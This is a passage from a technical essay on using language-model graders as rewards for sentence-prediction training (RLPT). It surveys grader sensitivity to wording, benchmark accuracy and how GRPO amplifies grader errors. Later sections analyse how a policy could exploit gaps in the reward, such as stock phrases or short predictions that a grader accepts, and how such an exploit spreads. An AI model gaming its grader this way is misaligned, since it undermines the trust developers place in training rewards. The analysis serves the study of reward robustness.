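P(*d*₁) · P(*d*₂ | *d*₁) · … · P(*dₖ* | *d*₁, …, *dₖ*₋₁)

Each factor is at most 1, so adding a detail can never raise the chance of a match. Suppose the policy has a 50% chance of predicting that the factory closed, then a 20% chance of getting the year right, and then a 50% chance of getting the reason right. *The factory closed* earns a reward half the time, while a full sentence that includes the year and reason earns one 5% of the time. In a group of eight rollouts, the short version would almost certainly succeed at least once, while the full sentence would have a 34% chance of doing so. If a group contained both versions, GRPO would tend to favor the short one.

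Stock phrases would make matching easier still, because many sentences open with *However* or *It is important to note that*, and a prediction consisting only of such a phrase matches every reference that begins with it. The ban on simplifying excludes a vague claim such as *The factory had problems*, which is not equivalent to any opening of the reference, but it allows a stock phrase that the author used.

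It can also be unclear where the matching part of the reference ends, because a paraphrase may change the order. *Because the river flooded, the factory closed in 1974* is a good paraphrase of the reference. If the policy predicts only *The river flooded*, it has matched the opening of this paraphrase but the end of the reference sentence. The prompt doesn't specify whether that counts. A prediction can also cover the first and third sentences of the reference but skip the second, or continue past the end of the text the grader receives, so that the grader has nothing to check the rest against.

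These gaps follow from the wording of the rule, and Li and colleagues do not report that a policy exploited them. The two predictions they print, one in each version, are full sentences. The longer responses they observed with the prefix reward don't show whether the policy exploited the gaps, because a response includes the reasoning as well as the predicted sentence. The average length of the extracted predictions during training would show whether the policy had learned to write shorter ones, but neither version includes it.

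### Rewording the graded text

Differences in wording can cause both false negatives and false positives, and Bulian and colleagues found both in the scores researchers used for question answering at the time. Raters judged 55% of the answers that failed exact matching to be equivalent to the reference. Token F1, a score based on shared words, gave zero to *0.5–1.4 m* when the reference was *50–140 cm*.

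Token F1 also gave high scores to wrong answers. The answer *P is not equal to NP* scored 0.84 against the reference *NP is not equal to co-NP*, which is a different claim about classes of computational problems. *June* scored 0.66 against *every June*, although raters did not consider them equivalent. These results don't show how often a current language model would accept a changed number or a swapped name.

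Language-model graders recognize many rewordings that exact matching misses, but small graders may still miss the less obvious ones. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared two versions of Qwen3, with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, as graders of answers with known references. Their accuracy differed by 1.4% on average. When they disagreed, the smaller model was usually more conservative, particularly in rejecting correct answers with unusual wording. In RLPT, such a grader would push the policy toward the author's phrasing, since a close copy would be more likely to be accepted than a free paraphrase.

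Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, ran a much larger test of rewording on a different task. Reward models had to rank a better answer above a worse one with no reference text, so guessing would get 50% of the rankings right. The researchers took the pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and applied 28 kinds of edit that should not change the ranking. Some edits paraphrased the text or added typos, while others put spaces around punctuation or wrapped everything in quotation marks.

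The table shows results for two models that Wu and colleagues trained, one in the standard way and the other to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores.

| Type of request | Standard model, original text | Standard model, after all edits | Drop from paraphrasing alone, standard model | Drop from paraphrasing alone, model trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points | 1.4 points |
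| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points | 6.4 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points | 3.9 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points | 5.5 points |

Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's accuracy by 5 to 12 points. Training on paraphrases helped a great deal for chat and safety, but not for difficult chat or reasoning. It also reduced the average drop from the other edits in all four categories, from 21.9 to 16.6 points in the case of reasoning. But accuracy on the original chat pairs fell from 93.6% to 90.5%.

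The published reward models that Wu and colleagues tested were also sensitive to wording, whether they output a number or generated a choice. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the better answer always puts its result in a box and the worse answer puts it under a heading. When the researchers swapped these formats, ranking accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, so part of the original accuracy had come from the formatting.

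Some of the other edits may have changed the meaning. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand. Another edit deletes one random word from the prompt and one from the answer. The researchers discarded the result if a measure of sentence similarity fell below 0.7, but deleting *not* would reverse the meaning and might leave the similarity high. Some changes in ranking may therefore have been reasonable responses to a changed text. The format swap and the added quotation marks avoid this problem because they leave the content unchanged.

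The results are indirect evidence about RLPT. A reference gives the grader something definite to check, which may make its verdicts steadier than rankings based on general quality. But the reference is also a second text whose wording can affect the verdict.

### Rewording the instructions

The wording of the grader's instructions is another source of variation. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took established grading prompts and had Claude 3 Opus write four alternative versions of each. They then gave the same material to five language models under all five versions of each prompt, with almost no randomness in the output. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Here the raters are the same model working from different prompts.

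In two of their tasks, the model scores a text against a reference on a scale from 1 to 5. In one, which is close to RLPT's task, it scores how closely the information in a prediction matches that in a reference. In the other, it scores an answer to a question against the known answer.

| Grader | Agreement on matching content | Agreement on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.47 |
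| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Running the same prompt five times gave an agreement of 0.89, so rewording accounts for most of the disagreement. Subasic and colleagues also gave ten human annotators reworded instructions across a range of grading tasks, and the annotators' agreement was 0.80.

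RLPT uses gpt-oss-120b as its grader, so that model's row is the most relevant to it. The model's verdicts on answers to questions were almost as stable when the instructions were reworded as when they were repeated unchanged, but its verdicts on matching content were among the least stable. A short answer usually has one fact to check, whereas a sentence has several, and the wording of the instructions may affect how much weight the model gives each one. How stably a model grades exam answers is therefore a poor guide to how stably it grades predicted sentences.

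The exact values may not be reliable. Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as disagreeing just as much as a 1 and a 5, so some of the instability would disappear with RLPT's yes-or-no verdict. The paper also gives two different overall averages, 0.24 in the text and 0.40 in the table. The reworded prompts were not always equivalent either. Annotators scored them 76 out of 100 on average for whether they asked for the same task. In one printed pair, the first prompt asks whether a response is *understandable* and the second asks whether it is *clear and easy to comprehend*. A text can be understandable without being easy, so a model that answers yes to the first and no to the second is not necessarily inconsistent.

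Rewording the prompt changed individual scores much more than overall accuracy. On the dataset for matching content, scores from the original prompt correlated at 0.42 with human scores, while the best alternative reached 0.44. Someone who only needs an average over many texts might therefore see little difference. But GRPO uses each verdict as a reward, so a change of wording can determine which rollouts the policy learns from.

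Changing the prompt can also change how systems rank. Subasic and colleagues ranked four language models by how well they answered questions from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset. A model's rank changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts, compared with at most 10% on two conversation tasks. The question-answering models may have had such similar scores that small changes could reorder them.

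Combining several prompts improves agreement with human scores but requires more grading. When Subasic and colleagues kept only the scores on which more than half of the five prompts agreed, the correlation with human scores on matching content rose to 0.63. This comparison favors the method because it excludes cases without a majority, which are probably the hardest. Across all tasks with more than two possible scores, about 41% of cases had no majority. Using five prompts in a full RLPT run would also raise the number of grader verdicts fivefold, to about 21 million.

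*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separated the effect of rewording from a model's ordinary randomness more carefully. The researchers tested 25 language models on 880 items, none of which involved matching a prediction to a reference. Each model judged each item four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. They measured how often the verdict stayed the same across wordings and subtracted how often it stayed the same when they repeated a prompt. A difference of −5 points means rewording changed five more verdicts per hundred than repetition did.

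| Task | Form of the verdict | Average effect of rewording on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is a statement factually correct? | Yes or no | −5.7 points |
| How coherent is a summary? | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Which response is better? | A or B | −4.5 points |
| Which passage answers the query better? | A or B | −3.4 points |

The effect was largest for coherence, which was scored on a five-point scale. It remained the largest after the researchers reduced that scale to two categories, so coherence judgments are less stable even with fewer scores to choose from. Answers to the yes-or-no question about facts were more stable, but models differed widely, with losses from about 1 to 14 points. Larger models within a family were not reliably more stable.

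After the researchers accounted for similarities between models from the same company, only the results for facts and coherence passed their threshold for a meaningful effect. They withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one prompt reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made the models look less consistent than they were. For the new version, they used a program to check that the answer options and their meanings matched, but no independent reader confirmed that both instructions in each pair required the same judgment.

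The two studies suggest that RLPT's choice of a yes-or-no verdict is sensible, but neither tested a yes-or-no judgment of whether a prediction matches a reference. They also suggest that the two versions of RLPT are harder to compare, because Li and colleagues reworded most of the grader's instructions between the 2025 and ACL versions, in addition to banning simplification. If average reward differed between runs with the two prompts, the new rule might not be the only reason.

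Language can have a similar effect. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a test by Fu and Liu of five language-model judges across 25 languages. The average Fleiss' kappa was about 0.3, and agreement was even lower in languages with little training data. RLPT's sources include Chinese and English Wikipedia, so a grader using a single prompt may not apply the same standard to all of its text.

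### Swapping the two texts

Language models that choose between two answers often favor the one they read first. Shi and colleagues, cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues, studied more than 100,000 judgments by twelve judges and found that this bias was strongest when the answers were close in quality. *JudgeSense* therefore presents each pair in both orders. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines both orders with three versions of the grading criteria, so each of five judges evaluates every item six times.

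These tests involve two competing answers, and the bias may not carry over to a prediction and a reference, which have different roles in the prompt. But swapping the prediction and the reference would be a simple test of a grader that uses the strict reward. Equivalence is symmetric, so if the verdict changes after the swap, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The test needs no human labels, but it would miss errors that the grader makes in both orders.

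The same test would not work for the prefix reward, because swapping the texts' roles can change the correct verdict. *The factory closed* matches an opening of *The factory closed in 1974 because the river flooded*, but the longer sentence does not match an opening of the shorter one. To test for an effect of order, a researcher would have to keep the labels "predicted" and "reference" on the same texts and change only which text the grader reads first.

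## How accurate graders are when no one is training against them

A grader can give the same verdict under every wording and still be wrong each time. To measure accuracy, researchers need answers that people have already judged. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the grader receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. Most of these tests use exam-style questions with short answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurately graders judge RLPT's predicted sentences.

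### Building a grader benchmark

For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions and reference answers from 41 sources covering mathematics, logic and general reasoning. They left out proofs and open-ended questions and kept four types of answer: numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice selections, and answers in words, which they call strings. They had 22 language models each answer 8,000 questions, producing 176,000 answers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct provisionally marked these answers, and the researchers gave human annotators four answers to each question, two marked correct and two marked wrong.

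At least two people judged each answer. The four annotators were students who had worked on language-model reasoning, and two doctoral students settled their disagreements. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, 250 of each answer type. Each question has one correct and one wrong answer, so a grader that guesses scores 50%.

The annotators could see the provisional marks, which may have influenced them, but they overruled many of the marks, since Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores only 83.25% on the finished benchmark. They could also skip answers they were unsure about and discard unsuitable ones. A grader used in training has to judge everything the policy writes, so its task is probably harder than the benchmark.

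To build VerifyBench-Hard, a harder version, the researchers collected about 1.45 million answers from 18 models. Five strong graders judged the answers, and the researchers kept only those that split the graders three to two. Annotators then labelled a sample of 2,000 without seeing any provisional marks. After exclusions, 1,000 answers remained, and 709 of them were wrong. Yan and colleagues attribute this imbalance to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers.

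Because of this selection, at most three of the five graders used to choose the answers can be right about any one of them, so their average cannot exceed 60% if they repeat their original verdicts. When the researchers tested the five graders again, they averaged 60.6%. One of them, Qwen3-32B, drops from 95.80% on the ordinary set to 71.80% on the hard one, and much of that drop comes from how the researchers chose the answers. This limit doesn't apply to graders that took no part in the selection.

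The other effect is that a program can get 70.9% accuracy on the hard set by rejecting every answer, which is higher than several capable models score. Macro F1 is better than accuracy at revealing such a program. It averages the F1 for correct answers with the F1 for wrong ones, where F1 combines precision and recall. Rejecting every answer gives a macro F1 of only about 41%.

### Scores by size and training

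The scores below come from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested the Qwen2.5 models, which differ mainly in size, along with GPT-4o and a model trained specifically to grade. The last column shows kappa on a separate set of 500 answers that the researchers themselves labelled.

| Grader | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | Kappa with human labels |
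|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 55.15% | 40.70% | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 83.95% | 67.70% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 88.35% | 75.20% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.05% | 80.20% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 92.40% | 78.40% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.30% | 78.30% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 94.15% | 84.30% | 0.90 |
| Multi-sub RM (7B, trained to grade) | 95.00% | 82.50% | 0.91 |

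The smallest model is close to useless as a grader. Most of the improvement comes between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and on the hard set there is no steady gain beyond 7 billion. Training can make up for a model's smaller size. Multi-sub RM, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 160,000 verdicts by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, beats that larger model in all three columns.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's kappa is almost as high as GPT-4o's, but it does nearly 17 points worse on the hard set. All 500 answers came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 300 were solutions to mathematics problems, where the grader often has only a final number to compare. With 500 answers, the margin of error on kappa is roughly ±0.05, so the 1.5B model's apparent lead over the 7B model is weak evidence that it grades better.

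These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer graders do better. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-Mini on two further benchmarks and compared it with published results for other graders. SCI-VerifyBench covers science, and *CompassVerifier* (2025) introduced VerifierBench together with a family of specialized graders.

| Grader | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
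|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.55% | 70.76% | 46.68% | 61.52% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.55% | 87.90% | 86.24% | 90.80% |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.60% | 91.90% | 89.70% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 96.30% | 90.29% | 86.76% | 90.77% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with AutoVerifier | 96.75% | 92.43% | 89.92% | 93.11% |

CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters but can run calculations, does slightly better than GPT-5.4-Mini on all three benchmarks that tested both. AutoVerifier also adds ordinary code. GPT-5.5 studied recurring errors on 5,000 examples and wrote short programs to handle some of them. These programs grade the cases they cover, about a third of the total, and GPT-5.4-Mini grades the rest.

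Many of these programs have built-in conventions about what counts as the same answer. One program accepts *6.79* when the reference is *6.79 Nm* if the question already asks for newton metres. Other cases depend on the purpose of the question. An answer of 1 + 3.14 is wrong if the question asks for exactly 1 + π, but it may be acceptable in an engineering problem.

The programs agreed with the benchmark's labels in all 2,665 cases they decided. That is surprisingly good given that some of the labels are doubtful, and an independent test on new data would make the result more convincing.

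Hard-set scores from different teams are difficult to compare. GPT-4o scores 72.60% in Yan and colleagues' table and 84.30% in Zhao, Liu and colleagues', and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 62.40% and 78.30% in the same two tables. The teams probably used the same answers, because both report 76.00% for math-verify, a program with fixed rules.

Different instructions may explain part of the gap. Yan and colleagues told graders to ignore details such as units and rounding, while Zhao, Liu and colleagues told them to reject anything unclear, which helps when 71% of the answers are wrong. But Multi-sub RM's two scores also differ by about ten points, even though both teams say they ran specialized graders with the graders' own prompts. On the ordinary set, GPT-4o's two scores differ by only a point.

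All three graders that Li and colleagues tried in RLPT appear in these tests.

| Grader | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10% | 51.50% | Yan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 83.95% | 67.70% | Zhao, Liu and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.85% | 87.90% | Yan and colleagues |

These figures are for exam answers, and Li and colleagues give none for predicted sentences. They fall in the same order as the RLPT results after 128 steps, but those results were so close that three short runs could produce the same order by chance.

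Yan and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO and several different graders. The accurate graders, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, produced clear gains, but they report that weak graders could make the policy worse. They both trained and tested the policy on mathematics, so bad rewards would show up in its test scores more directly than in RLPT.

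### From numbers to free text

Accuracy also depends on what the grader has to compare. These are Yan and colleagues' results on the ordinary set.

| Grader | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 85.6% | 75.6% | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.2% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 91.4% |

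The rule-based program is little better than guessing on words. The error rate of gpt-oss-120b rises from 0.8% on multiple choice to 8.6% on words. The hard set doesn't show this pattern, which is unsurprising because the graders had already disagreed on every answer in it.

Even the answers in words are mostly unlike predicted sentences. One question gives some facts about animals and asks what color Julius is, and the reference answer is *white*. Another asks for 19 words in alphabetical order, and the wrong answer leaves out *cortex* and *foot*. Yan and colleagues therefore separated answers that need a specific word from those that can express the same meaning in several ways. GPT-4o's accuracy was 93.31% on the first kind and 85.26% on the second. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell less, from 93.60% to 90.38%.

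This second kind is the closest match to RLPT's task, but judging from the percentages, it contains only 156 answers, or 8% of the benchmark, so GPT-4o's result on it has a margin of error of about 5.6 points. GPT-4o scored only 78.12% on equations, where it has to recognize when two formulas are equivalent, so free text isn't always the most difficult type.

Graders are much more accurate when they have a reference answer. Without one, Qwen3-32B's score on VerifyBench fell from 95.80% to 78.90%, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 94.00% to 75.75%. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) found an even larger difference on questions about a type of solar cell, where Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3% of wrong answers with the reference and 45.7% without it.

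Graders have more trouble matching human judgment on longer outputs. *L2-Bench* (2026), which covers tasks in language teaching, compared graders with people on 875 criteria. The best grader, DeepSeek V3.2, agreed with people 91.1% of the time, but kappa was only 0.746. These two numbers imply that chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement. Of the three prompts tested, the one that asked the grader to reason before giving its verdict produced the worst results.

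### How far to trust the human labels

A grader's measured accuracy depends on the human labels it is compared with, and people disagree more about free text than about numbers. Yan and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues call agreement among their five labellers high but give no figure. The best available comparison is the 92% agreement that Bulian and colleagues found on short answers. None of these studies reports agreement on whole predicted sentences, where raters would have more facts to compare.

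Some of the VerifyBench labels are doubtful. Yan and colleagues give four examples of errors by a gpt-oss model, all cases where it disagreed with the human label. In one, the reference gives the lower limit of a quantity as (√5 + 1)/2 and the answer gives √((3 + √5)/2). The annotators rejected the answer, but the model was right to accept it, because squaring both expressions shows that they are equal.

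In another case, the question is what color Lily is, and the reference answer is *yellow*. The answer being graded says that she may be yellow but that the text doesn't state it. The model rejected this as noncommittal, while the annotators accepted it. Either verdict is defensible, but on a very similar question about Julius, the annotators rejected an answer that didn't name a color.

Zhao, Shi and Shi found more problems of this kind when they examined 80 of the cases in which AutoVerifier still disagreed with the labels. They attributed 53 to annotation errors or ambiguity and 27 to the grader. They were judging their own system, and they did not examine cases where grader and label agreed but were both wrong. Even so, differences of a point or two between the best graders may be due to problems with the labels as much as to the graders. Other benchmarks can inherit the same errors. *Benchmarking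 LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), for example, reuses 316 answers from VerifyBench-Hard.

### What these error rates would mean for rewards

Half the answers in VerifyBench are correct, but a policy that predicts sentences is usually wrong, which lowers the grader's precision. Suppose 5% of predictions match and the grader's recall is 80%. If its false positive rate is 10%, only 30% of the predictions it rewards are correct. If the rate is 2%, 68% are correct, because out of 1,000 predictions the grader rewards 40 that match and 19 that do not.

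In general, if *p* is the share of predictions that match, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate:

share of rewarded predictions that are correct = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Even with gpt-oss-120b's low error rates, many of its rewards could go to wrong predictions. Its overall error rate on VerifyBench is 4.15%, but Yan and colleagues do not separate false positives from false negatives. If both rates are 4.15% and 5% of predictions are correct, 55% of its rewards go to correct predictions. If both rates are instead 8.6%, its error rate on answers in words, the share drops to 36%.

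In the solar-cell study, only 20.4% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-14B, grading with the reference, rejected 16.6% of the correct answers and accepted 10.3% of the wrong ones, so its grades put the accuracy of the answers at 25.2%. These figures imply that about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong, although its grades matched the true labels 88.4% of the time.

RLPT's true match rate is unknown, but its average reward gives some information about the grader, because it counts right and wrong acceptances alike:

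average reward = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*

This equation gives the match rate for an assumed recall and false positive rate, and the previous formula then gives the share of rewards that are correct. The table assumes 80% recall. Assuming 50% instead would change the results by less than six percentage points.

| False positive rate | Correct rewards if average reward is 0.05 | If it is 0.10 | If it is 0.20 |
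|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| 2% | 62% | 82% | 92% |
| 5% | 0% | 53% | 80% |
| 10% | Impossible | 0% | 57% |

In the RLPT experiment that compared the prefix and strict rewards, the average reward stayed at roughly 0.10 or below, so the grader, gpt-oss-120b, cannot have been very lenient. If it had accepted 45.7% of wrong predictions, as Qwen3-14B did without a reference, the average would have been at least 0.457. But a policy that made no correct predictions would still earn an average of 0.10 if the grader accepted one wrong prediction in ten.

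The grader rejected all eight rollouts in roughly 70% or more of groups, which narrows the range further. If it were equally likely to accept any wrong prediction, its false positive rate could be at most 4.4%, because 0.956⁸ is about 0.70. At that rate, with an average reward of 0.10, about 59% of rewards would be correct.

That estimate is optimistic if the errors cluster. Some references may be vague enough that the grader accepts several wrong predictions for the same prompt, while others produce no false positives. The overall false positive rate could then be higher than 4.4% even with 70% of groups receiving no reward. Human readers could check a random sample of 400 accepted predictions to estimate the share of correct rewards directly, to within about five percentage points.

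## How reinforcement learning amplifies a grader's mistakes

A sample of accepted predictions shows how often the grader is wrong about the current policy's output. The grader's mistakes then influence how each update changes what the policy writes. The damage depends on both the number of mistakes and whether they follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### One false positive among eight rollouts

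The weights that GRPO gives to the rollouts in a group are called advantages. For rollout *i*, with reward *rᵢ*:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If the grader accepts one rollout of eight, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, which gives advantages of +2.65 and −0.38. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

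| Rollouts accepted, out of eight | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | No update | No update |

A false positive carries the most weight on prompts where the policy almost never succeeds. It also causes an update when there should be none, since correct grading would have given all eight rollouts in the group a 0. A false negative on such a prompt has a milder effect, because if the grader rejects the only correct rollout, the policy learns nothing from that group.

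Even a low false positive rate produces many of these updates. If the grader accepts 2% of wrong outputs and judges each one independently, a group of eight wrong rollouts has a 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, chance of containing at least one accepted output. RLPT uses 1,024 groups per step. Suppose 850 of them contain only wrong predictions. About 723 groups, or 71% of the total, would earn no reward, which is close to the roughly 70% in RLPT's experiment. The other 127 would reinforce a wrong prediction, and they would make up at least 40% of the groups that produce an update.

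### Errors that affect all wrong outputs equally

These mistaken updates do less harm if they point in unrelated directions. Suppose the grader accepts every wrong output with the same probability *f* and rejects every correct one with the same probability *m*, whatever the output looks like. If the policy is correct with probability *c*, the earlier formula for the average reward becomes

*f* + (1 − *f* − *m*)*c*

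If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers (*f*) and rejects 20% of right ones (*m*), a policy that is right 5% of the time earns an average reward of 0.135, and one that is right half the time earns 0.45. The more accurate policy earns more whenever *f* + *m* is below 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this relation for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check decides the reward on tasks such as mathematics and programming.

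Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how quickly GRPO learns from such a grader. Let *b* be the probability of a wrong output for a given prompt, σ the standard deviation of the reward and η the learning rate. In their simplest model, which has one kind of correct output and one kind of wrong output:

d*b*/d*t* = −η · (*J*/σ) · *b*²(1 − *b*)², where *J* = 1 − *f* − *m*

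If *J* is positive, training eliminates wrong outputs. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong outputs replace correct ones. Random errors with a positive *J* therefore slow learning but don't change the final result. Suppose the policy is right 5% of the time, and the grader accepts 5% of wrong outputs (*f*) and rejects 20% of correct ones (*m*). By this formula, the policy learns 58% as fast as it would with a perfect grader.

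To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of Qwen2.5-3B while training it to write Python code. Accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. Most usable graders have a *J* well above zero. Qwen3-14B, for instance, had a *J* of about 0.73 when it graded the solar-cell answers with a reference.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the two error rates separately on a programming task. The table shows some of the results, measured by each run's best average score on unit tests.

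| False negative rate | 5% false positives | 30% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

The score falls clearly only in the bottom right corner, where *J* is zero and verdicts are random. Even there the model reached 0.781. A model can't learn programming from random verdicts, so a large part of every score probably reflects what it could do before training. All runs used the same random seed, so small differences between cells mean little. A best score would also hide any decline later in training.

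### Wrong answers in the answer key

Other studies put the errors in the reference answers. A wrong reference makes the grader reject correct outputs, but it produces a false positive only if the policy writes that particular wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the policy's rollouts can produce it and inactive otherwise.

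This distinction helps explain why results on noise appear to conflict. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) altered the answers to mathematics problems at random, mostly by adding or subtracting a small number. Training still worked well with 60% of the answers wrong. With 90% wrong, it did worse than training on a single problem with a correct answer. A policy is unlikely to produce a randomly altered number, so most of these labels were probably inactive, wasting prompts but rewarding few mistakes.

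*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which made the rewarded errors easier to reach. In most settings, replacing up to 30% of the labels this way made little difference. Beyond that, the results depended on the model and subject. Qwen tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but its performance on graph problems declined at 50%, as did Llama's. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that tolerance of noisy rewards depends on how well a model already fits the task. A model that can nearly do the task may need little from the reward, so its tolerance is weak evidence of how noisy rewards would affect it on harder material.

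Llama's training reward on mathematics was almost the same at every level of corruption because the model learned to give the wrong answers in the key, so the reward alone would not have revealed a problem.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the general claim that this kind of training is robust to noise. It argues, among other things, that random-error models fit real checkers poorly, because a checker with fixed rules always gives the same answer the same verdict. On a dataset with real errors, two techniques meant to stabilize training did no better than ordinary GRPO.

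### Errors tied to a feature of the output

A grader's overall error rate can hide a mistake that the policy can trigger repeatedly. Suppose a grader accepts 2% of wrong predictions. If these errors are random, every type of wrong prediction gets an average reward of 0.02. Now suppose that one in a thousand wrong predictions is a stock phrase, and the grader accepts 60% of those and about 1.9% of the rest. The overall rate is still about 2%, but a policy that always writes the stock phrase gets an average reward of 0.60.

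A real attempt at the next sentence earns much less reward than the stock phrase, about 0.10 if such attempts are right 10% of the time. Training therefore favors the stock phrase, and as it spreads, the false positive rate rises from 2% towards 60%, although the grader has not changed.

*J* stays positive throughout this example because the grader still accepts correct predictions more often than stock phrases. In that case, the model of Rad and colleagues predicts improvement, because it assumes that the policy can shift probability directly to correct outputs. In sentence prediction, the policy often can't predict the correct output, so the relevant comparison is between the exploit and a genuine attempt, which usually fails.

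*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examined errors of this kind in controlled RLVR experiments where the verifier consistently gave the wrong reward to outputs with a certain property. Depending on the type of error, the model learned more slowly, stopped improving early or collapsed. The researchers conclude that assessing a verifier requires knowing the pattern of its errors as well as their overall rate.

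Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depend on how an answer is written. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems, using rewards with a false positive rate of 20%. The false negative rate was 5% for answers in a standard format and 45% for answers in a riskier one, such as a decimal or an answer without the usual box. The two error rates added up to less than 1 in both formats, so a correct answer was always more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one in the same format. Even so, the model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 20.3 before training to 17.6 after.

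The cause of this drop isn't clear. Two methods that adjust the updates for known error rates raised the score above 31, even though both assume that the rates are the same for every output. Errors that depend on format may therefore explain only part of the drop.

In another experiment, Cai and colleagues used real graders instead of artificial errors. The table shows average scores on the same six benchmarks.

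| Model | Before training | Rewards from a rule-based checker | Rewards from a language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 |

Every model performed better when trained with the rule-based checker than with the judge, even though such checkers often reject correct answers in unusual formats. Llama performed worse after training with the judge than it had before training. This pattern would be explained if the models learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, but the scores alone don't show what kind of errors the judge made.

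### How a rare exploit spreads

A small model shows how quickly an exploit can take over. Suppose the policy chooses between an exploit, with probability *p*, and an honest attempt, with probability 1 − *p*. The grader accepts them at rates *a*ₑ and *a*ₕ, so the expected reward is

*R* = *p* · *a*ₑ + (1 − *p*) · *a*ₕ

A softmax policy gives each option an adjustable score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The difference between the two scores equals the log-odds of the exploit, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Training moves each score in proportion to its effect on *R*. For the exploit's score this effect is *p*(1 − *p*)(*a*ₑ − *a*ₕ), and for the honest score it is the same amount with a minus sign. The gap between them therefore grows at twice that rate:

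d/d*t* log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*a*ₑ − *a*ₕ)

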